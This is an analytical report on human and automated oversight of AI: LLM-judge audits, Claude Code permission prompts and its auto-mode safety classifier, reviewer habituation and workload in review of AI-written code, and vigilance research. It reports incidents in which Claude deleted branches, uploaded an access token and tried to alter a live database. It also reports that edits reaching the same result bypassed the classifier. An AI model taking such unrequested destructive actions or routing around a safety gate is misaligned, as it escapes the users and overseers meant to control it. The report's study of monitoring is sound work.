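With *d* at 8% and *a* at 5%, the judge's error rate is 0.03 / 0.90, or about 3.3%. More than half of the 40 disagreements would then be the auditors' mistakes. The company can check by having a second person decide those 40 cases, which takes two more hours. This second review can't find errors that the judge and the auditors share, because it covers only the cases where they disagree. *JABER* (2026) deals with labels from people and models that share a bias, and selects the next check for each label according to the expected loss.

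The disagreements can also reveal a bias in the judge. Suppose the second person sides with the auditors on 30 pairs, and the judge had chosen the longer answer in 25 of them. The judge probably favours length, since we would expect about 15 if it were equally likely to err towards longer and shorter answers. The company should also audit more pairs from small groups separately. If 2% of the pairs concern medical advice, for example, the audit contains about ten of them, too few to estimate an error rate.

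A random audit corrects few labels directly. If the judge is wrong on 800 of the 10,000 pairs and the auditors are always right, auditing 500 random pairs corrects about 40 labels. If a router instead finds 500 pairs on which the judge is wrong 40% of the time, people correct 200 labels, but the company learns nothing about the other 9,500 pairs.

### Should people get only the hardest cases?

One view is that people should write the principles and audit samples, and leave the individual labels to models. Bai and colleagues wanted people to oversee models through a small amount of clear, high-quality input. They argue that anyone can read 16 principles, but that tens of thousands of labels are too many to read and understand as a whole. The experiment by Lee and colleagues supports this view for short, ordinary texts.

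But Bai and colleagues chose their principles ad hoc for research, and they acknowledge that more automation may make it harder to see how decisions are made. A principle also doesn't determine how a judge will apply it, as the errors on objective criteria show. For medicine, law and employment, Lee and colleagues still recommend carefully trained human experts as the standard.

Routing keeps people involved in individual labels, but it changes which pairs they see. In the example above, a rater who sees a random selection would disagree with the judge on about one pair in twelve, while a rater who sees only routed pairs would disagree on two in five. Critics object that raters who see only borderline cases may lose their sense of what an ordinary good answer looks like and start to judge too harshly or too leniently.

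The routing experiments don't test this objection. *RLTHF* used stored labels, which could not change with the raters' workload, and Shi and colleagues did not compare raters who saw only difficult items with raters who saw a mixture. Xu and colleagues argue that routing should improve human labels because heavy workloads cause many of the mistakes, but didn't measure this. A proper test would randomly assign raters to a routed or a mixed queue for several weeks and compare their accuracy on the same ordinary items.

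Until someone runs it, a company can mix the random audit items and the routed items in one unlabeled queue. The raters then keep seeing ordinary cases, and the company gets its error estimate from the random ones. If difficult pairs take six minutes each instead of three, 500 of them and 500 random ones would take 75 of the 120 available hours. The raters would need that extra time, but Outlook Business reports that generalist raters at GlobalLogic received increasingly complex tasks, often without better pay, and that at least one of their colleagues had the time for each task cut in half.

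## Claude Code: what happens when people approve hundreds of actions

Unlike raters, who judge answers that a model has already written, people who use coding agents also have to judge actions before they take effect, usually in the middle of other work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer. By default, it asked for approval before each edit or command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

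These permission prompts give the user a chance to stop a harmful action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, lists incidents at the company in which Claude deleted remote branches of code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to run changes on a live database. In August, Anthropic made a model the default reviewer of such actions, saying it caught more dangerous commands than people did.

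### How people answer the prompts

Anthropic reported in March that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic found in a separate analysis that users spend an average of 20 hours a week in Claude Code. They may face hundreds of prompts a day, and reading 200 of them for 15 seconds each would take 50 minutes.

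Anthropic infers that many people click without reading. The approval rate alone can't establish this, because most commands are harmless. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it calculated the two figures the same way.

Users' settings are better evidence that they want fewer prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let Claude run certain shell commands without asking, and this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic puts the share who allowed every shell command at 5%. Another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad, since Claude can write a Python program that deletes files. At some point, 62% of users had turned off the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

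A tool that learns from past approvals could make this worse. Some research prototypes already use a developer's earlier decisions to determine when to ask again. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about permission decisions. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

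Even an attentive user may not have enough information to decide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do. A request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the file contains. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a standard command for clearing out old build files. The user sees the same prompt in two projects, but the command deletes only those files in one and, because the configuration differs, deletes the source code and its history in the other.

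### Plans and single steps

Claude can also present a plan for approval before it begins. Users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they examine plans more closely.

This comparison overstates the difference, because one plan covers many steps. If a task produces 16 prompts and the user rejects each with a 3% chance, the chance of at least one rejection is

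1 − 0.97^16 = 0.39.

A user could therefore object to 39% of tasks either way. The calculation assumes rejections are independent, but they probably cluster in tasks that are going badly. Many rejected plans may also have been safe but not what the user wanted.

Reviewing the plan still has advantages. The user reads one description of the whole approach instead of 16 fragments, and can change course before Claude has done any work. Rejecting a single command doesn't show whether the user objects to that command or to the whole approach. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users choose between reviewing the plan and reviewing individual commands. But if a plan only mentions rebuilding the project, the user won't learn from it that the build command deletes the source code, so plan review can't replace a check on dangerous steps.

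### How the classifier replaces the prompt

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as an option between approving every action and turning off the checks. Fixed rules allow actions that can't change anything, such as reading files, and edits inside the project folder, which version control can usually reverse. A classifier model decides whether to allow or block most other actions, including shell commands. While auto mode is on, Claude Code ignores users' standing rules that are broad enough to let arbitrary programs run.

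The classifier reads the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions, but not Claude's explanations, so a persuasive justification can't influence its decision. A quick first check leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower check reasons about the same material and makes the final decision. If that check blocks the action, Claude learns why and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

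Auto mode became the default for individual and Team subscriptions on 14 August. By 12 November, it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic's main evidence for the change is an experiment with 1,053 professional testers it hired through a research vendor. They worked in an environment built for the experiment. They knew that it was a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered.

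Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with the classifier's on the same commands.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
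| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers' detection rate was 13.6%, and the classifier's was 89%. With this many testers, random variation is only about two percentage points either way for each figure. A system that stopped a command whenever either the tester or the classifier flagged it would have caught 943, or 89.6%. That is six more than the 937 the classifier caught alone, and people would have had to answer every prompt to add them.

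The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those that it missed. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of six. Shi and colleagues found the same pattern among paid raters, who did worst on the items that the model also got wrong.

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session caught it about 17% of the time. After 50 or more prompts, the rate was about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers had seen 50 prompts, but about 110 testers in each group would be enough to reliably detect a drop this large.

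### How far the result applies to real work

The testers had less reason to be careful than developers working on their own projects, because they had no work to lose and may have assumed, correctly, that nothing bad could happen in a test environment. But they also knew they were being evaluated, and the planted command was meant to be obvious. Developers with something at stake would probably do better, though the experiment can't show by how much. If they caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still catch only 41%.

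The setting also removed people's normal advantage of knowing what they meant, because testers were given a stranger's project and an obviously dangerous command. When Anthropic tested the classifier in March on 52 overeager actions from real sessions, it missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) doesn't give permission to overwrite the branch's history. The developer who wrote that request would know this at once, if they read the approval prompt.

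Since each tester received only one planted command, the study gives an average detection rate for the group but not for any individual. The 143 catches could come from 1,053 people who each had a 13.6% chance of noticing, or from a small careful group that noticed almost everything. The difference matters to a company deciding whether some of its staff should keep approving commands by hand. Testing each person with several planted commands would distinguish these two cases. Airports already routinely use planted items with their baggage screeners.

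The fall from 17% to 5% also compares different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the organisers chose at random when the dangerous prompt appeared. If they didn't, people who click through quickly could be overrepresented among those who had already answered 50 prompts. If careful testers catch 25% of dangerous commands and careless ones 3%, a group with 64% careful testers would catch 17% and a group with 10% would catch 5%, even if nobody's attention changed. Longer sessions may also have involved different tasks. If the decline does reflect attention, the cause could be habituation or tiredness. Neither explanation covers what happens over months of reviewing, and open-source code review provides better data on that.

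Anthropic paid for the study and sells the product. It benefits if customers let Claude work longer without stopping, and in August it advertised that auto mode users on business plans ship about 25% more code changes. The outside vendor's role in the study offers some protection against bias, but Anthropic doesn't list the commands or say how many different ones the testers saw. If there were only a few dozen, the classifier's 89% would be based on far fewer independent cases than 1,053.

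A smaller experiment partly supports Anthropic's view of manual approval. Salerno and colleagues describe a study by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. People had explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond the agent's task. However, policies that users wrote in advance blocked fewer of these actions than either approval of each action or review by a model.

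Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, accepts that asking people to confirm every few steps won't produce safe behaviour. But he points out that the classifier still let through 11% of the commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims. He prefers to run agents where they can't access data or tools that could cause harm.

### How often the classifier blocks safe actions

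Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for either the classifier or the testers in the tester study. A detection rate means little without one, because a classifier that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053 dangerous ones.

The closest figure, from March, covers 10,000 real actions by Claude Code at Anthropic. Auto mode blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. The first check alone would have blocked 8.5%. The second check removed most of these false alarms but let through more of the dangerous actions. Anthropic has changed the classifier since then, so the current rate may differ.

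If both published rates held in ordinary use, the classifier would make about nine correct blocks and 40 wrong ones among 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. After a wrong block, Claude usually needs only one more attempt, whereas manual approval could require thousands of decisions. On these numbers, the classifier has a large advantage over someone who clicks through prompts, but its advantage over a careful reviewer is much less certain. In March, Anthropic called auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and in August it still recommended that people manually review high-stakes production changes.

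The missing rate can't be worked out from customers' experience. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing down legitimate tasks. But at the March rate of 0.4%, a session that sends 26 harmless actions to the classifier has a 10% chance of a wrong block (1 − 0.996^26), so false alarms alone could account for the Gusto figure. One engineer there said that the blocks he had seen made sense, which is some evidence that not all of them were false alarms.

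Wu, Chen and colleagues tested auto mode on pairs of harmless and harmful commands with identical text, and found that it wrongly blocked a small share of the harmless ones. They used an OpenAI model as the classifier, so their figures don't measure Anthropic's version. Both versions face the same difficulty, because a reviewer who sees only the text can't tell identical commands apart. The researchers' alternative runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and shows the reviewer what changed.

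Auto mode also leaves some actions unchecked. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on deliberately ambiguous requests. According to BestHub's summary, *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, 93 of the actions that changed something, or 36.8%, were file edits that never reached the classifier. When the expected command-line tool was missing, Claude often edited a file instead, which achieved the same result without being checked.

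### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 corresponds to damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Harm that scored 7 or higher and that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level.

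These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the monitoring flags. Suppose people ran the same number of sessions in each mode, and 100 sessions in each caused serious harm. If the monitoring flagged 1,600 manual sessions and 4,200 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both modes were equally dangerous. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

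Users also chose their mode, and Anthropic advised them to review high-stakes work by hand. Manual sessions may therefore have involved live databases more often and had more opportunity for serious damage. An A/B test of the two defaults would avoid both problems if it counted serious harm across all sessions, and Anthropic could have run one while introducing the new default in August.

### From approving to interrupting

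Users had begun to move away from step-by-step approval before auto mode existed. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), researchers analysed millions of interactions with Claude. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. They did so in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

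Anthropic concludes that people still oversee Claude Code as they gain experience, but they do it differently. New users check each action beforehand, while experienced ones watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The company argues that regulators shouldn't require human approval of every action, because this adds friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber also considers the evidence more nuanced than the claim that nobody reviews anything.

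The interruption figures could also fit a loss of oversight. Someone who has turned off the prompts can no longer reject a command and has to interrupt instead. If a new user gets two prompts in a turn and has a 7% chance of rejecting each, they reject at least one in about 14% of turns, more often than experienced users interrupt. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. People who reached 750 sessions within about five months of signing up were also unusually heavy users, and may have worked differently from the start.

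People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Stopping a dangerous action was not among the five common reasons that Anthropic lists. Interruptions are a good way to redirect work, but a command can delete a database before anyone reacts. By January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted over 45 minutes, and few people would watch every step for that long. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro told Vorwerck that he runs three or four sessions at once, and that one agent worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m.

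*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did so more often than those who didn't. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, but their answers fit the record of plans and prompts, in which people focus on what Claude is going to build and what it has built. The actions in between are poorly supervised when their effects never appear in the code, as when Claude copies a password or deletes a file elsewhere.

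### Extending auto mode to other apps

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps the following week, on individual and Team subscriptions. It said its August data applied specifically to Claude Code. People without programming experience might be even worse than the testers at judging technical prompts, but they may easily recognise an email they don't want to send.

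Mistakes outside software can also be harder to find afterwards. Anthropic's autonomy study notes that people can test and compare code before releasing it, but in some other fields, checking an agent's work takes as much expertise as doing it. Among the customers Vorwerck interviewed, a manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people. An engineer at Gusto goes back to checking each action by hand when Claude works on live infrastructure. Both see far fewer prompts than under the old default, and the remaining prompts are for actions they chose to review. Nobody has yet published a detection rate for people working this way.

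## Open-source code review: 400 reviewers of AI-written code over seven months

In Anthropic's experiment, testers who had already answered 50 prompts caught fewer dangerous commands, but nobody followed the same people over weeks or months. The public records of open-source projects make such tracking possible. Programmers propose changes to a project's code by submitting a pull request, which others can read, comment on and approve before a project member merges it. AI agents now submit pull requests too. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) collects 932,791 of these agent-written requests from OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code, up to August 2025. It includes reviews and comments for the 33,596 that went to projects with more than 100 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users).

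Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-written pull requests in the dataset receive no review, and that other AI agents do much of the reviewing that takes place.

### From 30% to 37% approval

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines the 400 people in its dataset who had each written at least ten reviews of AI-written pull requests, 11,429 reviews in total. The researchers compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, far too large an increase to be chance. The median delay between the opening of a pull request and the review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.

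They also divided the reviews into ten groups by the reviewer's experience at the time. The first and last groups differ more than the two halves do.

| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approve | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that formally request changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Reviews that only comment | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

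Even in the last tenth, reviewers withheld approval in 57.6% of their reviews, but one pull request can have several reviews. A reviewer who comments twice and then approves has an approval rate of 33%, even though the pull request was approved. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) examined pull requests from the same dataset that had received a review or comment. Projects merged 68% of Copilot's pull requests, which had 4.94 reviews each on average. The rise from 27.9% to 42.4%, or from one approval in every 3.6 reviews to one in every 2.4, could therefore mean that pull requests needed fewer rounds of review.

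The study reveals little about individuals. Yu and colleagues report that 52% of reviewers became more approving and 28% less. However, the median reviewer wrote only 17 reviews, or eight or nine in each half. If such a person approved a third of the time throughout, the difference between the halves would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of

√(2 × 0.33 × 0.67 / 8.5) = 0.23,

or 23 percentage points. The actual spread among reviewers was 25 points, so most of the differences between them could be random.

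Copilot was the only agent for which the rise clearly exceeded chance, at 9.1 points with a 95% interval of 5.8 to 12.3. But its pull requests begin on 19 May 2025, so they cover only about the last eleven weeks of the 207-day record. For Devin, which the dataset covers from the start, the rise was 3.8 points and could have been zero.

### What the checks rule out

Yu and colleagues tested whether approval rose with the date rather than with reviewers' experience. If an update had improved an agent in May, for example, new and experienced reviewers would both have approved more from then on. For each of 343 reviewers, the researchers fitted a regression that predicted approval from the number of earlier reviews and the date, leaving out the other 57 reviewers, who had always or never approved. Experience had a positive effect for 65% of reviewers. The date had a positive effect for 46% and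 almost no effect on average.

This is evidence against an improvement that reached all reviewers at once, but it is weak because experience and date increase together. If someone reviews two pull requests every week, the tenth comes in the fifth week, and a regression can't separate the effect of experience from the effect of date. A regression can separate them if reviewers work at an uneven pace, but even then 17 reviews provide little information.

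The median size of the pull requests did not fall, which rules out shorter pull requests as another explanation. Size is a poor measure of difficulty, but Pinna and colleagues also provide some evidence about difficulty. Projects merged 82% of documentation changes and 66% of new features, and new features made up a growing share of the pull requests from both Copilot and Devin. Easier tasks are therefore an unlikely explanation for these two agents, which had the most repeat reviewers.

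The researchers then collected 11,415 reviews of code written by people in the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved human-written code 37.8% of the time and AI-written code 30.7% of the time. By June, the approval rate for human-written code had fallen to 29.1%, about ten points below the rate for AI-written code. If reviewers had become more lenient in general, they would have approved more human-written code too.

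Only 26 reviewers had enough reviews of AI-written code in both periods, so this comparison does not track the same people. The agents also differ between the periods, because Codex and Copilot joined the dataset in mid-May and the January figure describes almost only Devin. Approval of AI-written code would also rise relative to human-written code if the agents had improved, and this check cannot rule that out.

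Finally, Yu and colleagues looked at people who had reviewed code from more than one agent. Approval rose by similar amounts for Codex, Copilot and Devin (8.7 to 9.8 points), which suggests that the reviewers changed, not just one agent's code. But the groups were small, and all these agents received updates during 2025.

### Habituation, justified trust or workload

The rise in approval has at least three possible explanations. Reviewers may have read less carefully after seeing many pull requests without a visible problem. They may have had good reason to trust the agents more. Or they may have had too much to review and approved code to clear the queue.

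Yu and colleagues favour habituation combined with a growing workload as the explanation, because reviewers left fewer comments as approvals rose. They think reviewers with justified trust would approve more often but inspect the code as thoroughly as before. This is debatable, since people reasonably spend less time checking a colleague whose work has been reliable. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the reduction in effort may be rational.

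The fall in comments could also result from the rise in approvals. If an approval contained 0.2 comments on average and any other review 1.3, an increase in approvals from 27.9% to 42.4% of reviews would lower the average from 0.99 comments per review to 0.83. That is a fall of 16% without anyone reading less carefully, compared with the 22% that Yu and colleagues found. Comparing early approvals only with late approvals would avoid this problem.

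There is also some evidence that reviewers' growing trust is justified. Most of the 239 practitioners surveyed for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) said they initially trust AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones. If reviewers start out too suspicious, growing approval may be a correction. Reviewers may also have learned to use the agents better. Duma and colleagues found that people in these reviews are often steering the agent, so some comments are instructions for its next attempt. Someone who learns to give clearer instructions would get better code, write fewer comments and approve sooner. The checks on date, size and human-written code don't rule this out, because the effect would depend on experience and apply only to AI-written code.

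To choose between the explanations, researchers would need to know how many faulty changes the reviewers approved. The invented example below shows why. Each row represents 100 pull requests.

| | Faulty | Faulty and approved | Sound and approved | Approval rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early reviews | 70 | 5 | 25 | 30% | 93% |
| Late reviews, better agents | 62 | 5 | 32 | 37% | 92% |
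| Late reviews, less attention | 70 | 12 | 25 | 37% | 83% |

The approval rate rises from 30% to 37% whether the agents improve or the reviewers pay less attention. The number of faulty changes approved stays at five per hundred if the agents improve, but rises to 12 if the reviewers pay less attention. A developer who trained an agent on the approvals in the second case would reward it for seven more faulty changes per hundred.

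AIDev doesn't record defects found after merging. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It compares 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people in Python projects, and finds that the agents' code was about as likely as the human-written code to introduce a bug, or less likely. This makes a large number of bad approvals improbable, but an average over all merged code can't show whether a reviewer's fiftieth approval was worse than their fifth. Comparing how often the same reviewer's early and late approvals led to bugs would show this.

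Merge rates also provide little evidence that projects became less strict. Pinna and colleagues found that only Devin's merge rate rose consistently, while Copilot's remained stable during the weeks in which its reviewers became more approving. This is consistent with pull requests needing fewer rounds of review, but not conclusive, because the merge rate includes decisions by people who had just started reviewing Copilot's code.

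The existing data could help test the workload explanation. If workload is the cause, the same reviewer should approve more in busy weeks than in quiet ones, whereas the effect of habituation should persist when the queue is short. Yu and colleagues report only a weak link between delay and approval, which could be due to chance. They recommend rotating reviewers and auditing long runs of approvals, whichever explanation is right.

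### Can software detect inattention from comments?

In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) tested whether reviewers' comments become vague or repetitive before their decisions get worse. If so, software could warn a company early about inattentive reviewers. They studied the same 11,429 reviews, using 10,104 comments on specific lines of code.

The researchers measured how varied the comments' vocabulary was, how predictable the words were, how often comments referred to particular code or files, and whether they contained something the author could act on, such as a question or a request to rename something. None of these measures declined reliably with experience. Average comment length also barely changed, from 17.6 to 17.5 words. So although reviewers wrote fewer comments, their comments were as specific and useful as before.

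Comment wording also changed too late to give early warning of changes in approval. The researchers divided the reviews into 50 steps of experience and used a Granger test, which checks whether past values of one series improve predictions of another beyond what its own past provides. Changes in approval helped to predict later changes in how often comments mentioned specific code. The only positive result in the other direction disappeared once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Prediction doesn't prove causation, but a monitoring tool based on comment wording would probably have raised an alert only after approvals had shifted.

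A less transparent method did find a change. A language model converted each comment into 384 numbers representing its meaning, and reviewers' later comments differed from their earlier ones more than if the same comments had been split at random. Reviewers changed in different directions, which explains why the averages stayed flat. The change may also come from the code they were reviewing, because comments written in the same week often concern the same part of it.

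The researchers then trained a classifier to decide whether five consecutive comments came from the later half of a reviewer's history. Its F1 score, which combines the share of late groups it found with the share of its "late" labels that were correct, was 0.74. Always answering "late" would have scored 0.71. The classifier found 88% of the late groups but also labelled about 62% of the early ones as late. Yu and colleagues consider the method usable for monitoring habituation, but the label shows only where comments fall in a reviewer's history. Comments could be labelled late because the reviewer had stopped reading, but also because the reviewer had become more skilled or had moved to another part of the project.

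A company that wants to monitor reviewers' attention would therefore do better to start with approvals, comment counts and review times, which it can measure without a language model. These measures can show that a reviewer's behaviour has changed, but not whether the reviewer now misses more faults.

### A company that set out to double its output

The AIDev records don't show how much other work the reviewers had. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies this workload at an unnamed software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of Cursor and Claude Code. The researchers obtained records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

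Comparing AI users with non-users would be misleading because early adopters were already much more productive. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then adjusted for the change among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. If a developer's output rises by 25% while these coworkers' output rises by 10%, the estimated effect is 1.25 / 1.10, or about 14%. This assumes that without AI, the developer's output and the coworkers' output would have followed the same trend.

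Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. In their main estimate, the researchers attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI, mostly from accumulated use. The exact size is uncertain because two stricter methods, which compared developers only with colleagues who had not yet adopted AI, gave smaller effects that were not statistically significant at the 5% level.

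The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, because more people were also submitting them, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without a comment stayed at around half.

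The amount of human review increased, which these percentages don't show. Applying them to the growth in volume gives roughly the following numbers for every 100 pull requests at the start.

| | Before the mandate | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 145 |
| No human review | 11 | 100 |

Commented reviews rose from 39 to 65, but there were 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each person wrote only slightly more. This matches the finding by He and colleagues that the median reviewer wrote about three commented reviews a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have done about as much detailed reviewing as before and handled the rest quickly or not at all. The share of code that receives careful attention can therefore fall sharply even if no reviewer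 becomes less attentive. However, an approval without comment may still follow a careful reading, and the records can't show how often it did.

People reviewed AI-written pull requests no less closely than others. After the mandate, these pull requests received about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, adjusted for size, and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge or closure. The number of review rounds was the same. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a larger study by Zhong and colleagues, covering 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code.

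He and colleagues had some of the outcome data that the AIDev studies lacked. The merge rate fell slightly, from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change also declined slightly. Soon after merging AI-written code, developers were more likely to submit a bug fix, but they were also more likely to submit new features, so bug fixes did not rise disproportionately. Quality did not drop suddenly, even though almost a third of pull requests no longer had a human reviewer.

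These results don't show that the lost reviews were unnecessary. The automated reviewers may have caught the same faults, or the AI-written code may have contained fewer of them. A revert also requires someone to notice a problem, so security holes and hard-to-maintain code could go uncounted for a long time. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times as AI use accumulated, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, and He and colleagues couldn't tell whether these fixed old faults or new ones in AI-written code. The company was also unusually favourable to AI, so other companies may get different results.

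### Fatigue from overseeing AI

More checking may also exhaust the people who do it. The consulting firm BCG surveyed 1,488 full-time workers at large US companies and published the results in *Harvard Business Review* in March 2026. BCG's *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026) links mental fatigue from overusing or constantly monitoring AI tools to more errors and a greater wish to quit. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced this fatigue. People who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk.

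Hallsworth writes in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, a commentary on the survey, that workers who had to supervise AI closely reported 12% more mental fatigue. Those who could confidently hand repetitive tasks to AI felt better. Allwork.Space's *Heavy AI Use Is Causing “Brain Fry” Among Workers, Study Finds* (2026) reports that workers with brain fry had 33% more decision fatigue.

These findings rely on workers' self-reports. Knowing that someone has ever had such fatigue doesn't show how often it occurred or how long it lasted. People with stressful jobs may supervise more AI systems and also be tired for other reasons, so the survey can't establish that oversight caused the fatigue. The 14% are at most about 208 people, so comparisons among them are uncertain. A stronger study would randomly vary how many AI outputs people check and count the faults they miss.

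Hallsworth points out that people who oversee AI can also have too little to do. A reviewer who must keep making sense of unfamiliar code may need fewer systems to supervise and some hours away from oversight. Someone who signs off on outputs that are nearly always right may need to practise the work without AI, and giving them fewer decisions could make them even less engaged.

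## Cancer screening: expert reviewers over hours and over months

In cancer screening, unlike in the code review records, researchers can find out which verdicts were wrong. If a specialist flags a woman's breast X-rays, further tests show whether she has cancer. If the specialist clears her and a cancer causes symptoms within the next few years, screening may have missed it. Researchers can therefore calculate detection and false alarm rates from millions of routine decisions.

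### Mackworth's clock and the 30-minute limit

Research on vigilance began with British airborne radar operators in the Second World War, who missed more signals the longer they searched for German submarines. In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the test he designed, in which observers watched a clock hand move in regular steps for two hours and reported the rare occasions when it jumped two steps at once. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then declined more slowly.

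Mackworth recommended limiting such watches to 30 minutes. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) recounts his finding that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, while urging people to pay attention had no effect. Medicine later adopted similar limits. For example, guidance for cervical screening laboratories in England called for a break every 10 to 15 minutes.

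Mackworth's results might not apply to medical screening. His observers watched for a double jump of a clock hand, which is over in a moment, whereas an X-ray stays on the screen until the specialist has decided. They also had no patient to worry about. Testing this is difficult because cancers are rare. When researchers in England published the largest test so far, only four of the 608 studies on the vigilance decrement in the medical database Medline had examined people doing their real jobs.

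### 200 women's mammograms without a break

*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed the decisions 360 experts made about mammograms (breast X-rays) from 1,069,566 women in England's screening programme. Screening found cancer in 8,761 of these women, and symptoms led to a cancer diagnosis in another 2,046 within three years. The software recorded the time of every decision, so the researchers could count how many women an expert had assessed since their last gap of 20 minutes or more between decisions.

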